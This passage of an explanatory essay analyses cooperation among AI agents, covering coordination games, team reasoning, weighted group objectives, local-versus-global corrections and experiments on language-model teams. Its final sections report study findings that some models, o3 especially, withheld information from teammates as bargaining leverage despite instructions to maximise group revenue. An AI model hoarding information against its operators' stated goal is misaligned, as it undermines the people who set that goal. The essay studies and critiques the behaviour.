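| **First agent: 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **First agent: 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Option 3 is each agent's best choice against a partner that chooses at random, so both start there and receive a payoff of 5. The first agent then discovers that switching to option 2 raises the payoff to 6. The second agent follows, and the payoff rises to 7. They stay there because the payoff would fall by 37 points if either agent moved to option 1 alone. If the first agent expects its partner to choose only between options 1 and 2, option 1 is its best choice only when the partner chooses option 1 more than about 73% of the time. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term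 *shadowed equilibrium* for this situation, in which a good action looks bad until the partner chooses it often enough.

Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that saw each other's choices and estimated a payoff for every joint action. These agents could learn that a payoff of 10 or 11 was available, but they did little better because they still judged each option by what their partner had been doing. In the penalty game, they reached 10 every time when they valued each option by its best possible payoff, weighted by the chance that the partner would match it. Without the weighting, they did poorly because options 1 and 3 looked equally good and neither agent could tell which one the other would pick.

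Later training methods have the same difficulty. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) defines 25-round versions of the penalty and climbing games. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), an optimistic method earned the equivalent of 10 a round in the penalty game and 11 in the climbing game. The three methods compared with it earned 2 a round in the penalty game at every penalty from 25 to 100, and 6 or 7 in the climbing game. With no penalty, all four earned 10. New methods, including *QSIM* (2026), are still tested on the climbing game.

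Language-model agents can often tell from their instructions which result is best, so they don't have to find it by trial and error. But training on a team reward does work by trial and error, so a team could learn to avoid a good division of labour because early attempts at it scored badly when only one agent did its part.

### The same payoff with different information

Agents can also work against each other because they know different things. Suppose the two editors each write half of the board's briefing, and both want it to be as useful as possible. On 70% of days the board has an hour and needs a full briefing. On the other 30% it has ten minutes and needs a short one. A briefing of the right length is worth 10, one of the wrong length is worth 4, and one with a short half and a full half is worth 0. Only the first editor sees the board's schedule.

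On a busy day, the first editor shortens its half while the second, expecting a normal day, fills in the details. This way, their briefings are worth 7 on average. If the first editor ignored the schedule and both always wrote in full, the average would rise to 8.2. If the first editor passes the schedule on, both can choose the right length every day and every briefing can be worth 10, so the message is worth up to 1.8 per briefing.

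The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of such problems in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). The members of a team share one payoff but have different information, and a solution gives each member a rule for acting on what it knows. Ignoring free and accurate information never helps someone working alone, but it can help a team, because a member that acts on information its partners lack may do something that no longer fits with their actions.

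These editors already have a common goal, although someone who saw only the edits might conclude that their goals conflicted, since one cuts and the other adds. Prompting them to pursue a common goal would therefore change nothing, and they need a message about the schedule instead.

### Reasoning as a team

Suppose instead that both agents know everything about the A-or-B game with payoffs of 10, 6 and 0, and that each knows the other is rational. Game theorists call this kind of game Hi-Lo. Standard game theory cannot derive that both should choose A, even though this seems obvious and Gold and Sugden report that the overwhelming majority of people in experiments choose the better option. Each option is the best response to itself, so an agent has a reason to choose A only if it already has a reason to expect the other to choose A.

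An agent with no idea what its partner will do can't justify choosing A by treating both options as equally likely, even though that assumption favours A. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, explain that if this argument were sound, the partner would follow it too and choose A for certain, which contradicts the assumption. Making the agents care more about each other doesn't help either, because their payoffs are already equal and any weighted average of the two leaves the payoff table unchanged.

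Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden separately proposed *team reasoning* as the answer. A player who reasons this way asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?". It looks for the combination of actions best for the group, then does its own part. In Hi-Lo the player chooses A, and in the climbing game it goes straight to option 1.

In Gold and Sugden's account, team reasoning requires the players to have common knowledge that each of them thinks of the group as a single agent, that each wants the same payoff maximised, and that one combination is uniquely best. Common knowledge means that everyone knows these facts, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. A common-goal prompt may not provide this. An agent told to maximise the team's result learns nothing about its partners' goals unless the prompt also states that they have the same instruction. When two combinations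 are equally good, as in the penalty game or the two-car game with shared payoffs, team reasoning does not determine which one to choose.

Bacharach and Sugden differ on what a player should do when it is unsure whether the others will do their part. In Sugden's theory, a player needs assurance that they will. In Bacharach's, each player reasons as a team member with probability ω, and those who do so choose the plan with the highest expected payoff for the group. Suppose agents that don't reason as team members always choose option 2 in the climbing game. With ω at 90%, a plan to try for 11 yields 3.6 on average, because 18% of attempts end in the −30 mismatch. The plan beats the safe 7 only when ω exceeds about 95%. In Hi-Lo, where a mismatch does less harm, 75% is enough if the agents that don't reason as team members choose B.

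Agents can coordinate more easily if they can talk, especially if they share a payoff. Gold and Colman describe an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann that promises to cooperate can be worthless. In his version of the Stag Hunt, a player benefits if its partner hunts the stag, even if it plans to hunt a hare itself, so it would promise to hunt the stag either way. With a common payoff, an agent that plans to choose B wants its partner to choose B too, so it has no reason to announce A, and its partner can believe what it announces. A builder who knows the best option can also name it in every agent's prompt.

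### Sharing part of the payoff

A builder may want agents that give some weight to the group while still pursuing their own tasks. Suppose each car in the two-car game maximises (1 − λ) times its own payoff plus λ times the average payoff, where λ is between 0 and 1. In the jam, staying is worth 3. A car that leaves gets 2 for itself and raises the average to 4, so leaving is worth 2(1 − λ) + 4λ = 2 + 2λ. This is more than 3 only if λ is above one half. If λ is below one half, the jam persists even though the cars give some weight to the average payoff.

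Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, propose the same weighting for language-model agents. Agent i maximises

U_i = (1 − λ)R_i + λW/n

where R_i is its own payoff, W is the sum of all the agents' payoffs and n is the number of agents. They analyse a congestion game in which agents draw on a shared resource, such as the number of requests that an outside service accepts per minute. Agent i demands an amount x_i, the total demand is X, and the capacity is C. Its own payoff is

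R_i = x_i − (β/n) max(0, X − C)

Each unit of demand is worth 1 to the agent that makes it. Each unit above capacity imposes a loss of β on the group, split equally among the agents. Mumcu and Yilmaz assume that β is greater than 1, so overload harms the group, but less than n, so an agent still gains by adding to it.

To find out when an agent stops adding to an overload, consider one more unit of demand. It changes the agent's own payoff by 1 − β/n and the group's total by 1 − β. The agent's weighted payoff therefore changes by

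(1 − λ)(1 − β/n) + λ(1 − β)/n

The agent has no reason to add the unit if this is zero or less. Multiplying by n and collecting terms gives n − β − λ(n − 1) ≤ 0, and so the threshold is

λ* = (n − β)/(n − 1)

For five agents and β = 1.6, the threshold is 3.4/4 = 0.85. At λ = 0.8, each agent still demands as much as it can, as a selfish one would. At λ = 0.9, the agents together demand only enough to fill the capacity. The payoff doesn't determine how they divide it, so one agent may get far more than the others.

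With 100 agents, the threshold is 98.4/99, or about 0.994. It is this high because each agent bears a cost of only β/n for each extra unit, which is 0.32 with five agents but 0.016 with 100. Giving weight to the group doesn't change this cost, because every agent bears the same cost and the average is therefore the same. It only reduces the weight on the agent's own gain, from 1 at λ = 0 to 1/n at λ = 1. In a large group, that weight has to fall almost to 1/n before the cost outweighs the gain.

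Large groups do not always need more sharing, though. Apt and Schäfer's result for a public goods game, in which contributions are multiplied and split equally, gives the same formula when written in terms of λ. But in their Prisoner's Dilemma for many players, each cooperator pays a cost and gives a fixed benefit to *every* other player. If the cost is 1 and the benefit 2, the necessary λ falls from 0.67 with two players to 0.42 with five and 0.34 with 100. The total benefit of one player's cooperation grows with the group in that game, whereas the total harm from an extra unit in the congestion game stays at β. A builder therefore needs to know whether one agent's action affects each of the others less as the team grows.

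### What the simulation tested

Mumcu and Yilmaz simulated the congestion game with five agents, a capacity of 20 and 20 steps per run. They used five models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At a severity of β = 1.6, overload was common at low λ and fell sharply near the predicted threshold of 0.85, though more gradually for some models. For one model, Phi-3.5-mini, they also raised the severity to 3, which lowers the predicted threshold to 0.5. Overload then persisted when λ was below 0.5 and disappeared at 0.5 and above.

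The models' only part in this result was to propose candidate demands. Formulas scored each candidate for the agent and for the group, and the program chose the one with the highest weighted score. No model had to decide how much the group mattered, so the simulation tests the decision rule much more than it tests a model's willingness to follow an instruction about group welfare.

The experiment is also a loose test of the threshold. The private score was the agent's demand divided by the maximum allowed demand, which leaves out the agent's share of the congestion cost. The group score was predicted welfare divided by a fixed reference value, and Mumcu and Yilmaz suggest using the capacity for this. With that value, the rule would switch at a λ of about 0.87 if the maximum demand were 5 and about 0.77 if it were 10, while the theorem gives 0.85 in both cases. The experiment always used five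 agents, so it did not test the prediction that large groups need almost complete sharing.

### Thresholds and gradual improvement

In Cosentino and colleagues' regression model, by contrast, the agents' errors fall with the square of the gap between their targets, so bringing the targets even slightly closer has some effect. The difference comes from how an agent's incentive changes as it acts. In the regression model, an agent's incentive to move the guess weakens as the guess approaches its target, so a small change in one target slightly shifts the balance point. In the congestion game, an extra unit above capacity is worth the same to an agent however much it already demands. The agent therefore adds either as much as it can or nothing, and a higher λ matters only once it turns the gain from each extra unit into a loss.

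The same contrast appears between two games about shared resources. In Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, an agent's payoff is the fraction of the resource it uses multiplied by the fraction that nobody uses. Each extra bit of use adds less to the payoff than the one before, so the incentive changes gradually. The table shows the group's total payoff at equilibrium as a share of the best possible total, with five agents in each game. The congestion game has β = 1.6, a capacity of 20 and a maximum demand of 10 per agent.

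| Weight on the group (λ) | Congestion game | Commons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 97% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Apt and Schäfer prove that in the commons, the best outcome is an equilibrium only under complete sharing. The congestion game needs a λ of only 0.85, so the commons is the harder case by that standard. But at a λ of 0.8, the agents in the commons have already gained most of what sharing can give them, while those in the congestion game have gained nothing.

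This matters for experiments with common-goal prompts, which may only partly shift an agent's effective objective toward the shared one. If agents choose between separate options, such as whether to retry a failed request, a weak prompt may have no visible effect even though a slightly stronger one would work. If they can make small adjustments, such as to the length of a draft, even a weak prompt should have a measurable effect.

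## Dividing one goal into local objectives

Agents whose only goal is to improve the group's result may still be unable to tell what would improve it. In a large job, each agent works on one part and judges its work by a local standard, such as the tests for its own code. An agent can then improve its part while making the group's result worse.

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give the example of a service that stores prices in a database. One agent caches prices to speed up reads, and makes the existing update function delete the cached copy of any price it changes. Another agent, working from the original code, adds a function that changes many prices in the database at once. Each change works alone, and the two merge without a textual conflict. But if the new function lowers a price from 100 to 80, the service may still return 100, because the new function doesn't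 delete the cached copy.

To study such failures, they built 36 tasks around functions from Django, a web framework, each with a scripted change that the agent could not see. GPT-5.5's code failed after merging in 105 of 108 runs. A message describing the change prevented the failure in 82% of runs. These rates are weak evidence of how often such failures occur in everyday work. Only one occurred in 834 runs on tasks taken from pairs of changes that Django's developers had accepted, perhaps because the developers had already made those changes compatible.

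### What a local objective leaves out

*Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) develops a theory of how agents can work on separate parts of a solution and still improve the whole. The shared solution x consists of blocks x_1 to x_m, and agent b controls block x_b. The *global loss* F(x) measures how bad the whole solution is. The *local objective* L_b(u) is a loss for a candidate u for agent b's block, and it may ignore u's effects on the other blocks.

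If agent b alone replaces its block with u, the global loss changes by

f_b(u; x) = F(x₋b, u) − F(x)

where x₋b stands for all the other blocks. The *exact correction* is the part of this change that the local objective misses:

R_b(u; x) = f_b(u; x) + L_b(x_b) − L_b(u)

Agents usually have only an approximation, R̂_b, so agent b looks for a candidate that minimises the *corrected objective*

f̂_b(u; x) = L_b(u) − L_b(x_b) + R̂_b(u; x)

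In one example, two agents choose x_1 and x_2, each either 0 or 1. Each agent's local loss equals its own choice, so both prefer 0. The global loss is (1 − x_1) + (1 − x_2) + ¼(x_1 − x_2)², which is lower when the agents choose 1 and when they agree. If both start at 0, the global loss is 2. When the first agent switches to 1, the global loss falls by 0.75 but its local loss rises by 1. The exact correction is the change in global loss minus the change in local loss, or −1.75. The correction for the second agent is then −2.25, because its switch also ends the disagreement. The corrected local objective therefore changes with the state of the work, as it does for the adaptive helper in Cosentino and colleagues' model.

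A useful correction has to differ between candidates, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. An instruction to "keep the whole project in mind" may therefore have no effect if the agent can't tell how its options affect the other parts of the project.

With exact corrections, every agent ranks its candidates by their effect on F, so they are effectively playing a common-payoff game. The idea predates language models, and *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls an agent's utility "factored" if the overall system benefits whenever that utility rises. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, any "difference utility", which is the system's score minus an amount the agent cannot influence, is factored. Such utilities can also be easier to learn from than the system's score, because they depend less on what the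 other agents do.

### Searching, checking and merging

In each round, all agents start from the same frozen solution. Each tries up to H candidates and returns the one with the best corrected score, or its current block if it finds nothing better. A verifier then inserts each proposal separately and calculates F exactly, and a coordinator decides which proposals to accept.

Two proposals that each help alone can do harm together, as when both cars in the two-car game leave the motorway at once. The coordinator therefore sorts the blocks into κ groups so that no two blocks in a group affect the same term of F, which makes the gains within a group add up exactly. It then accepts the improving proposals from the group with the largest total gain. This keeps at least 1/κ of the gains summed over all groups, and F never rises. If every pair of blocks might interact, each group contains one block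 and the coordinator accepts one proposal per round. Alternatively, the coordinator can check combinations of proposals and accept the best one, which takes at most seven checks for three agents.

### How close the team gets

Let F* be the lowest possible global loss and Δ(x) = F(x) − F* the remaining gap. Ilin and Richtárik make three assumptions, about the corrections, the search and the task.

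The corrections need to be accurate only at u*_b, the candidate that would lower F the most, and U_b, the candidate the agent returns.

|R̂_b(u*_b; x) − R_b(u*_b; x)| ≤ δ*_b

E|R̂_b(U_b; x) − R_b(U_b; x)| ≤ δᵁ_b

Here E denotes an average over the randomness in the agents' search.

The search must capture, on average, at least a fraction q_b(H) = 1 − (1 − ρ_b)^H of the improvement available under the corrected objective, where ρ_b lies between 0 and 1:

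E[−f̂_b(U_b; x)] ≥ q_b(H) × [−min_u f̂_b(u; x)]

With ρ_b = 0.3, for example, three steps capture about 66%.

The task must allow single agents to make progress whenever the solution is not optimal. If D_b(x) is the largest reduction in F that agent b could achieve alone, there must be a constant μ, above 0 and at most 1, such that

Σ_b D_b(x) ≥ μΔ(x)

Lemma 1 gives the cost of inaccurate corrections to one agent. If g_b is the gain that the verifier finds in its proposal, then

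E[g_b] ≥ q_b(H)D_b(x) − q_b(H)δ*_b − δᵁ_b

The agent captures part of what it could achieve, less what it may lose by underrating the best candidate or overrating the one it returns. Theorem 2 follows by adding up these gains, keeping 1/κ of them and applying the assumption about the task. With q(H) as the smallest q_b(H), define

α = μq(H)/κ

B = (1/κ) Σ_b [q_b(H)δ*_b + δᵁ_b]

After K rounds, the expected gap satisfies

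E[Δ(x^K)] ≤ (1 − α)^K Δ(x^0) + (B/α)[1 − (1 − α)^K]

The starting gap's contribution to the bound shrinks by a fraction α each round, so the bound approaches B/α, the *error floor*. Suppose three agents have μ = 0.5, q = 2/3 and κ = 3, which gives α = 1/9. If the corrections are exact at the best candidates but off by 1 on average at the returned ones, then B = 1 and the floor is 9. With a starting gap of 100, the bound falls to 37 after ten rounds. Unlimited private search would lower the floor only to 6, while halving the correction error would lower it to 4.5.

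The floor is zero exactly when B is zero, which requires δ*_b and δᵁ_b to be zero for every agent. Exact corrections everywhere are sufficient for this but not necessary. Another version of the theorem has no floor, because its errors shrink in proportion to the improvement still available. B/α is the floor of an upper bound, so a team may do better. For example, an error does no harm if it doesn't change which candidate scores best.

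### Changes that agents must make together

Suppose two agents each maintain one module of a program, and the modules exchange data in an old format. The global loss is 1 if both use the old format, 0 if both use a new one, and 2 if they differ. Starting from the old format, either agent would raise the loss from 1 to 2 by switching alone. Ilin and Richtárik call this a *single-block trap*. It is the same problem as an inferior equilibrium in a common-payoff game. Even perfect corrections don't solve it, because switching alone really would raise the loss.

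The assumption about the task rules out such traps. In the example, both D_b are zero while the gap is 1, so no positive μ satisfies the assumption. When there are finitely many solutions, a positive μ exists exactly when, at every suboptimal solution, some agent can make an improvement alone.

Better merging doesn't help either, because the agents at a trap have nothing to propose. Ilin and Richtárik suggest two remedies but do not test them. One agent could be given both blocks after a stall, or agents could submit several candidates, including some that are harmful on their own, so that the coordinator can test pairs.

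Giving one agent both sides of a change seems to help with real code. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of requirements with a joint test that passes only if both changes are present and share an interface. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 86% of them as a single agent, but two copies working in parallel, unaware of each other, completed 57%. When the requirements called for incompatible edits to the same code, success fell from 62% to 16%. A communication channel recovered only a small part of the loss. Agents often discussed the right interface but read messages too late or failed to follow the agreed design. But each agent served a different developer, so the experiment does not show how well a team with one stated goal would do.

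### Robot teams with and without corrections

Ilin and Richtárik chose to test their theory on robot routing rather than software because they could calculate the best routing plan exactly. Nine robots have at most 48 time steps to cross a 16-by-16 grid with walls. The loss is the sum of their arrival times, plus 100 for each collision and a penalty of more than 100 for each robot that does not arrive. Three agents, all running OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, control three robots each and give up to three answers per round.

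An agent's local objective covers only its own robots. After the verifier finds a collision with another agent's robot, the agent's prompt shows that robot's route, and the agent's score includes collisions between the two robots. In one run, the last collision occurred when two robots belonging to different agents swapped cells. One agent moved its robot to an equally short route, which lowered the global loss from 244 to the optimum of 144 without changing that agent's local loss.

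The researchers compared the team with a single agent that saw every robot and changed one route per answer. They also compared it with parallel copies of that agent, one per team agent. For a larger task, they stacked two maps as the floors of a building, with 18 robots and six team agents. In the table, a safe run ends with every robot delivered and no collisions, and the gap is the final loss minus the optimum. The nine-robot averages cover both maps.

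| | Nine robots: safe runs | Mean gap | Mean search time | 18 robots: safe runs | Mean gap | Mean search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single agent** | 39 of 40 | 15.8 | 575 s | 20 of 20 | 28.6 | 1,149 s |
| **Parallel single agents** | 37 of 40 | 20.2 | 326 s | 20 of 20 | 21.4 | 517 s |
| **Team, one proposal per floor** | 40 of 40 | 6.5 | 482 s | 20 of 20 | 13.1 | 656 s |
| **Team, best combination** | 40 of 40 | 9.1 | 325 s | 20 of 20 | 18.2 | 452 s |
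| **Team without corrections** | 2 of 20 | 247.3 | 252 s | 0 of 10 | 494.5 | 382 s |

Corrections made the largest difference by far. On the first map, the uncorrected team delivered all nine robots in every run, but each final plan still had between one and five collisions, all between robots of different agents. Without the collision penalty, the average gap would have been 3.1, so the agents had done their own parts well. In 13 of the 20 nine-robot runs, the plan stopped changing because every agent's routes were already optimal under its local objective, which left the team in a biased equilibrium far from the best joint outcome.

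Even with corrections, about 31% of the proposals that worked for an agent's own robots led to a collision with another agent's robot, so the checks were also necessary. When the coordinator merged all changes without checking them, the plan got worse in 69 of 333 rounds.

The evidence that a team beats a single agent is weaker. With nine robots, parallel single agents were faster than the team that accepted one proposal per round, though the single agents' plans were worse. With 18 robots, the median search took 595 seconds for that team and 1,200 for the single agent. But the team's six agents never ran together. Since robots on different floors can't collide, the researchers paired recordings of three-agent runs from the two maps. The comparison shows how a single agent performs with twice as many robots, but doesn't test whether six agents can coordinate.

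The experiment also did not test common-goal prompts. Removing the corrections took away information about other agents' robots, and even the corrected agents never saw the global loss. An instruction to avoid all collisions would not have given the uncorrected agents the other robots' positions.

The theorem's bound held in every round for both teams that checked their merges, but it was loose. On the first map, the bound ended at 254 for the team that accepted one proposal per round, while the actual gap averaged 5.9. Six of that team's 40 nine-robot runs ended in single-block traps, all within 3 of the optimum.

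### Inaccurate and costly corrections

A synthetic task without language models tested the error floor directly. Six simple search programs each set eight binary variables, and three had the wrong local target. Without corrections, none of 2,000 runs reached the optimum, and the average gap fell from 58.6 to 31 and stayed there. With exact corrections, every run reached the optimum.

The researchers then added an error of fixed size and random sign to each correction coefficient. An error of 0.5 had no effect because it never changed a decision. An error of 1 left an average gap of 3.1 with eight search steps per round and 2.8 with 32. At an error of 2, the gap was about 30 in both cases. As the theorem predicts, longer private search could not make up for a bad correction.

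Corrections also take time to obtain. In a study with the database engine SQLite, a program could either learn from the queries it had already run which groups of records were slow to read, or count the records in advance. Learning took 0.65 times as long as counting when a few slow groups kept recurring, but 1.64 times as long when slow groups were common and rarely recurred.

### Goals without an exact verifier

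All these guarantees apply only to F as the verifier calculates it. Arrival times and collisions are easy to calculate, but whether a briefing helps the board decide is not. The editors' team could count how many of the board's ten questions a draft leaves unanswered, and corrections would then stop one editor from deleting another's answers. But they would not protect the paragraph on the factory's safety record, because it answers none of the ten questions.

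A language model could judge the drafts instead. If it always gave the same draft the same score, that score could serve as F, but the theorem would then limit only the distance from the draft the judge rates best, not how far that draft is from what the board needs. If the score varied between readings of the same draft, the coordinator could also accept changes that made the draft worse. A team in which nobody tracks the overall aim doesn't have even this imperfect check.

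Useful corrections are also harder to produce for prose than for routes. In the routing task, the system could calculate the collision penalty for any route. Ilin and Richtárik point out that without some such structure, the scores of candidates already tried don't reliably predict the scores of others. An editor who learns that one cut made the briefing worse still doesn't know which other cuts would.

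*Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (2026) analyses an orchestrator that assigns subtasks to workers. The workers reach only an approximate equilibrium, with an error that depends on how the orchestrator splits the task. Agents that each write one chapter fit Ilin and Richtárik's model reasonably well, but the cutter and the completer do not, because both edit the same text.

Open-ended work still has some exact requirements, such as a word limit or figures that must agree across chapters, and a program can enforce those better than a model can. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) studies inconsistencies between the outputs of an agent's components. Asking another language model to reconcile the outputs reduced the average inconsistency from 0.214 to 0.028 but made 7 of 100 cases worse. An exact calculation removed the inconsistency in about a millisecond per case.

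## Telling agents to maximise a group total when helping is free

The robot teams never received a common-goal prompt. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave one to teams of ten agents that needed information from each other. The agents lost nothing by sharing information, which makes this an easier test than a social dilemma, where an agent has to give something up to help the group.

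### Ten agents and 100 pieces of information

Each agent plays an employee of a fictional company and starts with its own share of 100 pieces of information, such as departmental budgets and quarterly sales figures. It always has two open tasks, each requiring four particular pieces, and gets a new task whenever it submits one. A public directory lists who has which piece.

A run lasts 20 rounds, and the agents take turns in random order. On its turn, an agent may request and send any number of pieces and submit any task for which it has all four pieces. An agent keeps a copy of every piece it sends. It can also send a false value, but that only reduces the recipient's revenue.

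Every prompt gives the agent the goal of "maximizing the system's overall revenue" and tells it to cooperate with the others. Each task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it. Agent i's own revenue R_i therefore depends only on its own submissions, while the group total is

W = R_1 + R_2 + … + R_10

Sending a piece leaves R_i unchanged and can raise W. The instruction therefore gives an agent a reason to share but its own payoff doesn't, a mismatch that Yadav and colleagues call the *instruction-utility gap*. In the congestion game with five agents, an agent had to put a weight of 0.85 on the group before it stopped adding to the overload. Here any weight above zero is enough, because sharing doesn't lower the agent's own payoff. Even a prompt that barely shifted the agents' effective objectives should therefore get them to share, unless the team has started to bargain. An agent can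 then gain by holding a piece back until it gets something in return.

For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits every finished task. It requests pieces in one round and submits the task in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time should complete 200 tasks in 20 rounds. The program averaged 204 because copies of the pieces spread, so agents sometimes already had everything a new task needed.

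Yadav and colleagues call this score the perfect-play ceiling, but the rules allow a higher score. If every agent sent all its pieces to everyone in the first round, each could submit both its tasks in every later round, for a total of at least 380. The percentages below are shares of the paper's ceiling of 204.

### How far the teams fell short

The researchers tested eight models from 2025 or earlier, with five runs each. All ten agents in a run used the same model. The "Requests answered" column gives truthful replies as a percentage of requests. It can exceed 100% because it includes pieces that nobody requested. The last column covers only tasks for which an agent had all four pieces, and gives the share that were submitted.

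| Model | Tasks | Share of ceiling | Requests answered | Ready tasks submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini-2.5-Pro** | 161.0 | 78.9% | 108.1% | 99.8% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 132.0 | 64.7% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| **o3-mini** | 102.8 | 50.4% | 94.6% | 95.4% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 93.5 | 45.8% | 52.0% | 89.6% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 78.7 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 95.1% |
| **Gemini-2.5-Flash** | 62.2 | 30.5% | 65.9% | 67.9% |
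| **o3** | 34.4 | 16.9% | 60.1% | 44.6% |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 11.8 | 5.8% | 77.0% | 11.0% |

Although all these agents had the same stated objective, most teams completed less than half as much as a very simple program. But every team received the group goal, so we can't tell how much it helped. Agents told to maximise their own revenue might have done worse or about the same.

The most surprising difference between models is that o3 completed a third as many tasks as o3-mini, despite being more capable. Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation. Across the eight models, the correlation between tasks completed and scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, was only 0.16. But with eight data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so the results are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. They support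 only the weaker claim that a capable model can do badly at this task.

### Automating requests or replies

A team can fall short because its agents don't share, or because they fail to request the right pieces or submit their tasks. Yadav and colleagues call the first a failure of cooperation and the second a failure of competence. To separate the two, they automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program requests every missing piece from every listed holder in every round, and the agents decide whether to reply. In the other, the program answers all requests truthfully, and the agents only have to make requests and submit tasks.

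| Model | Baseline | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini-2.5-Pro** | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| **o3-mini** | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| **Gemini-2.5-Flash** | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| **o3** | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

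Gemini-2.5-Flash did well when it only had to reply and submit, so its main problem was making requests. By contrast, the OpenAI models o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini exceeded 90% of the ceiling when replies were automated but stayed below 20% when requests were automated. Yadav and colleagues infer that these models can do the work but withhold information. In the lay summary of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, they write that many models "refused" to help.

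### Unwilling or overloaded

That interpretation does not fit o3-mini well. At baseline it answered 94.6% of requests and completed 103 tasks. If reluctance to share were limiting its output, automating the requests should have raised that output or left it unchanged. Instead, output fell to about 35 tasks.

Part of the fall came from agents failing to submit tasks for which they had all the pieces, which is not a failure to share. With automated requests, o3-mini submitted only 60.7% of these tasks, down from 95.4%. The problem is even clearer with GPT-5-mini, whose output fell from 79 tasks to 38 even though it answered 65% of its requests, up from 45%. Its submission of ready tasks dropped from 95% to 71%.

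Message overload alone doesn't seem to explain the collapse. The program repeats unanswered requests every round, but the reported averages imply that o3-mini's traffic rose only from about two messages per agent per turn to about four, while Gemini-2.5-Pro handled about three and nearly reached the ceiling. An agent that didn't write its own requests may also lose track of what it is waiting for, though the experiment didn't test this.

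The number of completed tasks is also a poor measure of how much an agent withholds, because the same response rate can produce very different totals. Agents can't discard tasks, so a piece that never arrives blocks one of the recipient's two slots for the rest of the run. When requests were automated, o3-mini answered 76.5% of them. If every repeated request had a fresh 76.5% chance of success, the team would reach about 70% of the ceiling, by a simple calculation. If the holders instead refused the same requests every time, each agent's two slots would soon fill with tasks it couldn't complete, and the team would complete about 13 tasks, or 6% of the ceiling.

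The appendix further weakens the case against o3-mini. A table on run length lists o3-mini's response rate as 70.5%, while the main table lists 94.6% for what appear to be the same baseline runs. If the lower figure is right, o3-mini answered a slightly larger share of requests after the change, but its output still fell by two thirds.

In the same table, GPT-5-mini answered essentially all requests in ten-round runs and reached 66% of the ceiling, compared with 39% in 20-round runs. A fixed unwillingness to help should have shown up in the short runs too. The growing record in each agent's context might explain the decline, but DeepSeek-R1 did better in 30 rounds than in 20, so length can't be the only factor.

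Yadav and colleagues also doubled the team to 20 agents and reported that o3-mini's efficiency fell from 95% to 47%. This comparison seems to mix two measures. The figure for the smaller team is the share of ready tasks that were submitted, but every model's figure for 20 agents equals the number of tasks completed divided by 400, which is roughly its share of the larger team's ceiling. Measured against the ceiling both times, o3-mini went from 50% to 47% and o3 from 17% to 18%, so adding partners did not overwhelm o3-mini. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did perform worse in the larger team.

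Automating replies also fails to show whether a model is unwilling to reply or bad at it. To reply, an agent has to name the right recipient, copy the exact name of the piece and include its value. Automation does all of this for the agent, so a score of 92% shows only that o3-mini can request and submit when those are its only tasks. A model that was willing to reply but bad at it would look uncooperative by this method.

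### What the agents wrote

The evidence of deliberate withholding is much stronger for o3. Each agent had to explain its strategy for the turn in a "private thoughts" field. The researchers searched 8,807 of these entries for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's entries and 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's, but in none from Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one entry, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip".

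For o3-mini, the figure was 0.1%. This analysis used different runs from the baseline, and o3-mini averaged only 27 tasks in them, fewer than with automated requests. So even when its teams did very badly, its agents almost never wrote about holding anything back.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a model may write reasons that justify a choice without having caused it. Agents had to give these reasons as part of their answer, so they need not match any reasoning a model did beforehand. The stated reasons were also only loosely related to results, since GPT-4.1-mini rarely wrote about withholding but had the worst score.

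Some of o3's entries may reflect a misunderstanding of the rules. One reads "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need," but a sender always retains what it sends. This rule is missing from the example prompt in the appendix, where sending is described as a way to "transfer" information. An agent could infer the rule from its list of pieces after a send, but one that didn't would think helping meant losing the information it sent. The prompt also includes a board with every agent's individual revenue, which is odd given the instruction to care only about the total.

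Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the best performer, wrote in one entry that it was fulfilling requests first "to build goodwill". That could mean it cared about the group's revenue or that it expected favours in return. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, propose experiments to separate such motives, such as varying whether the partner will learn of the agent's choice. If an agent helps less when its partner won't find out, it was helping at least partly for a later return. An agent that helps only for favours may stop when no favour is likely, for example in the last round. Perrault and Wilder also found that changing the framing of the task and the agent's role could dramatically change the behaviour of current frontier models, so a model's score in one environment may not carry over to another.

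### A goal, a procedure and an incentive

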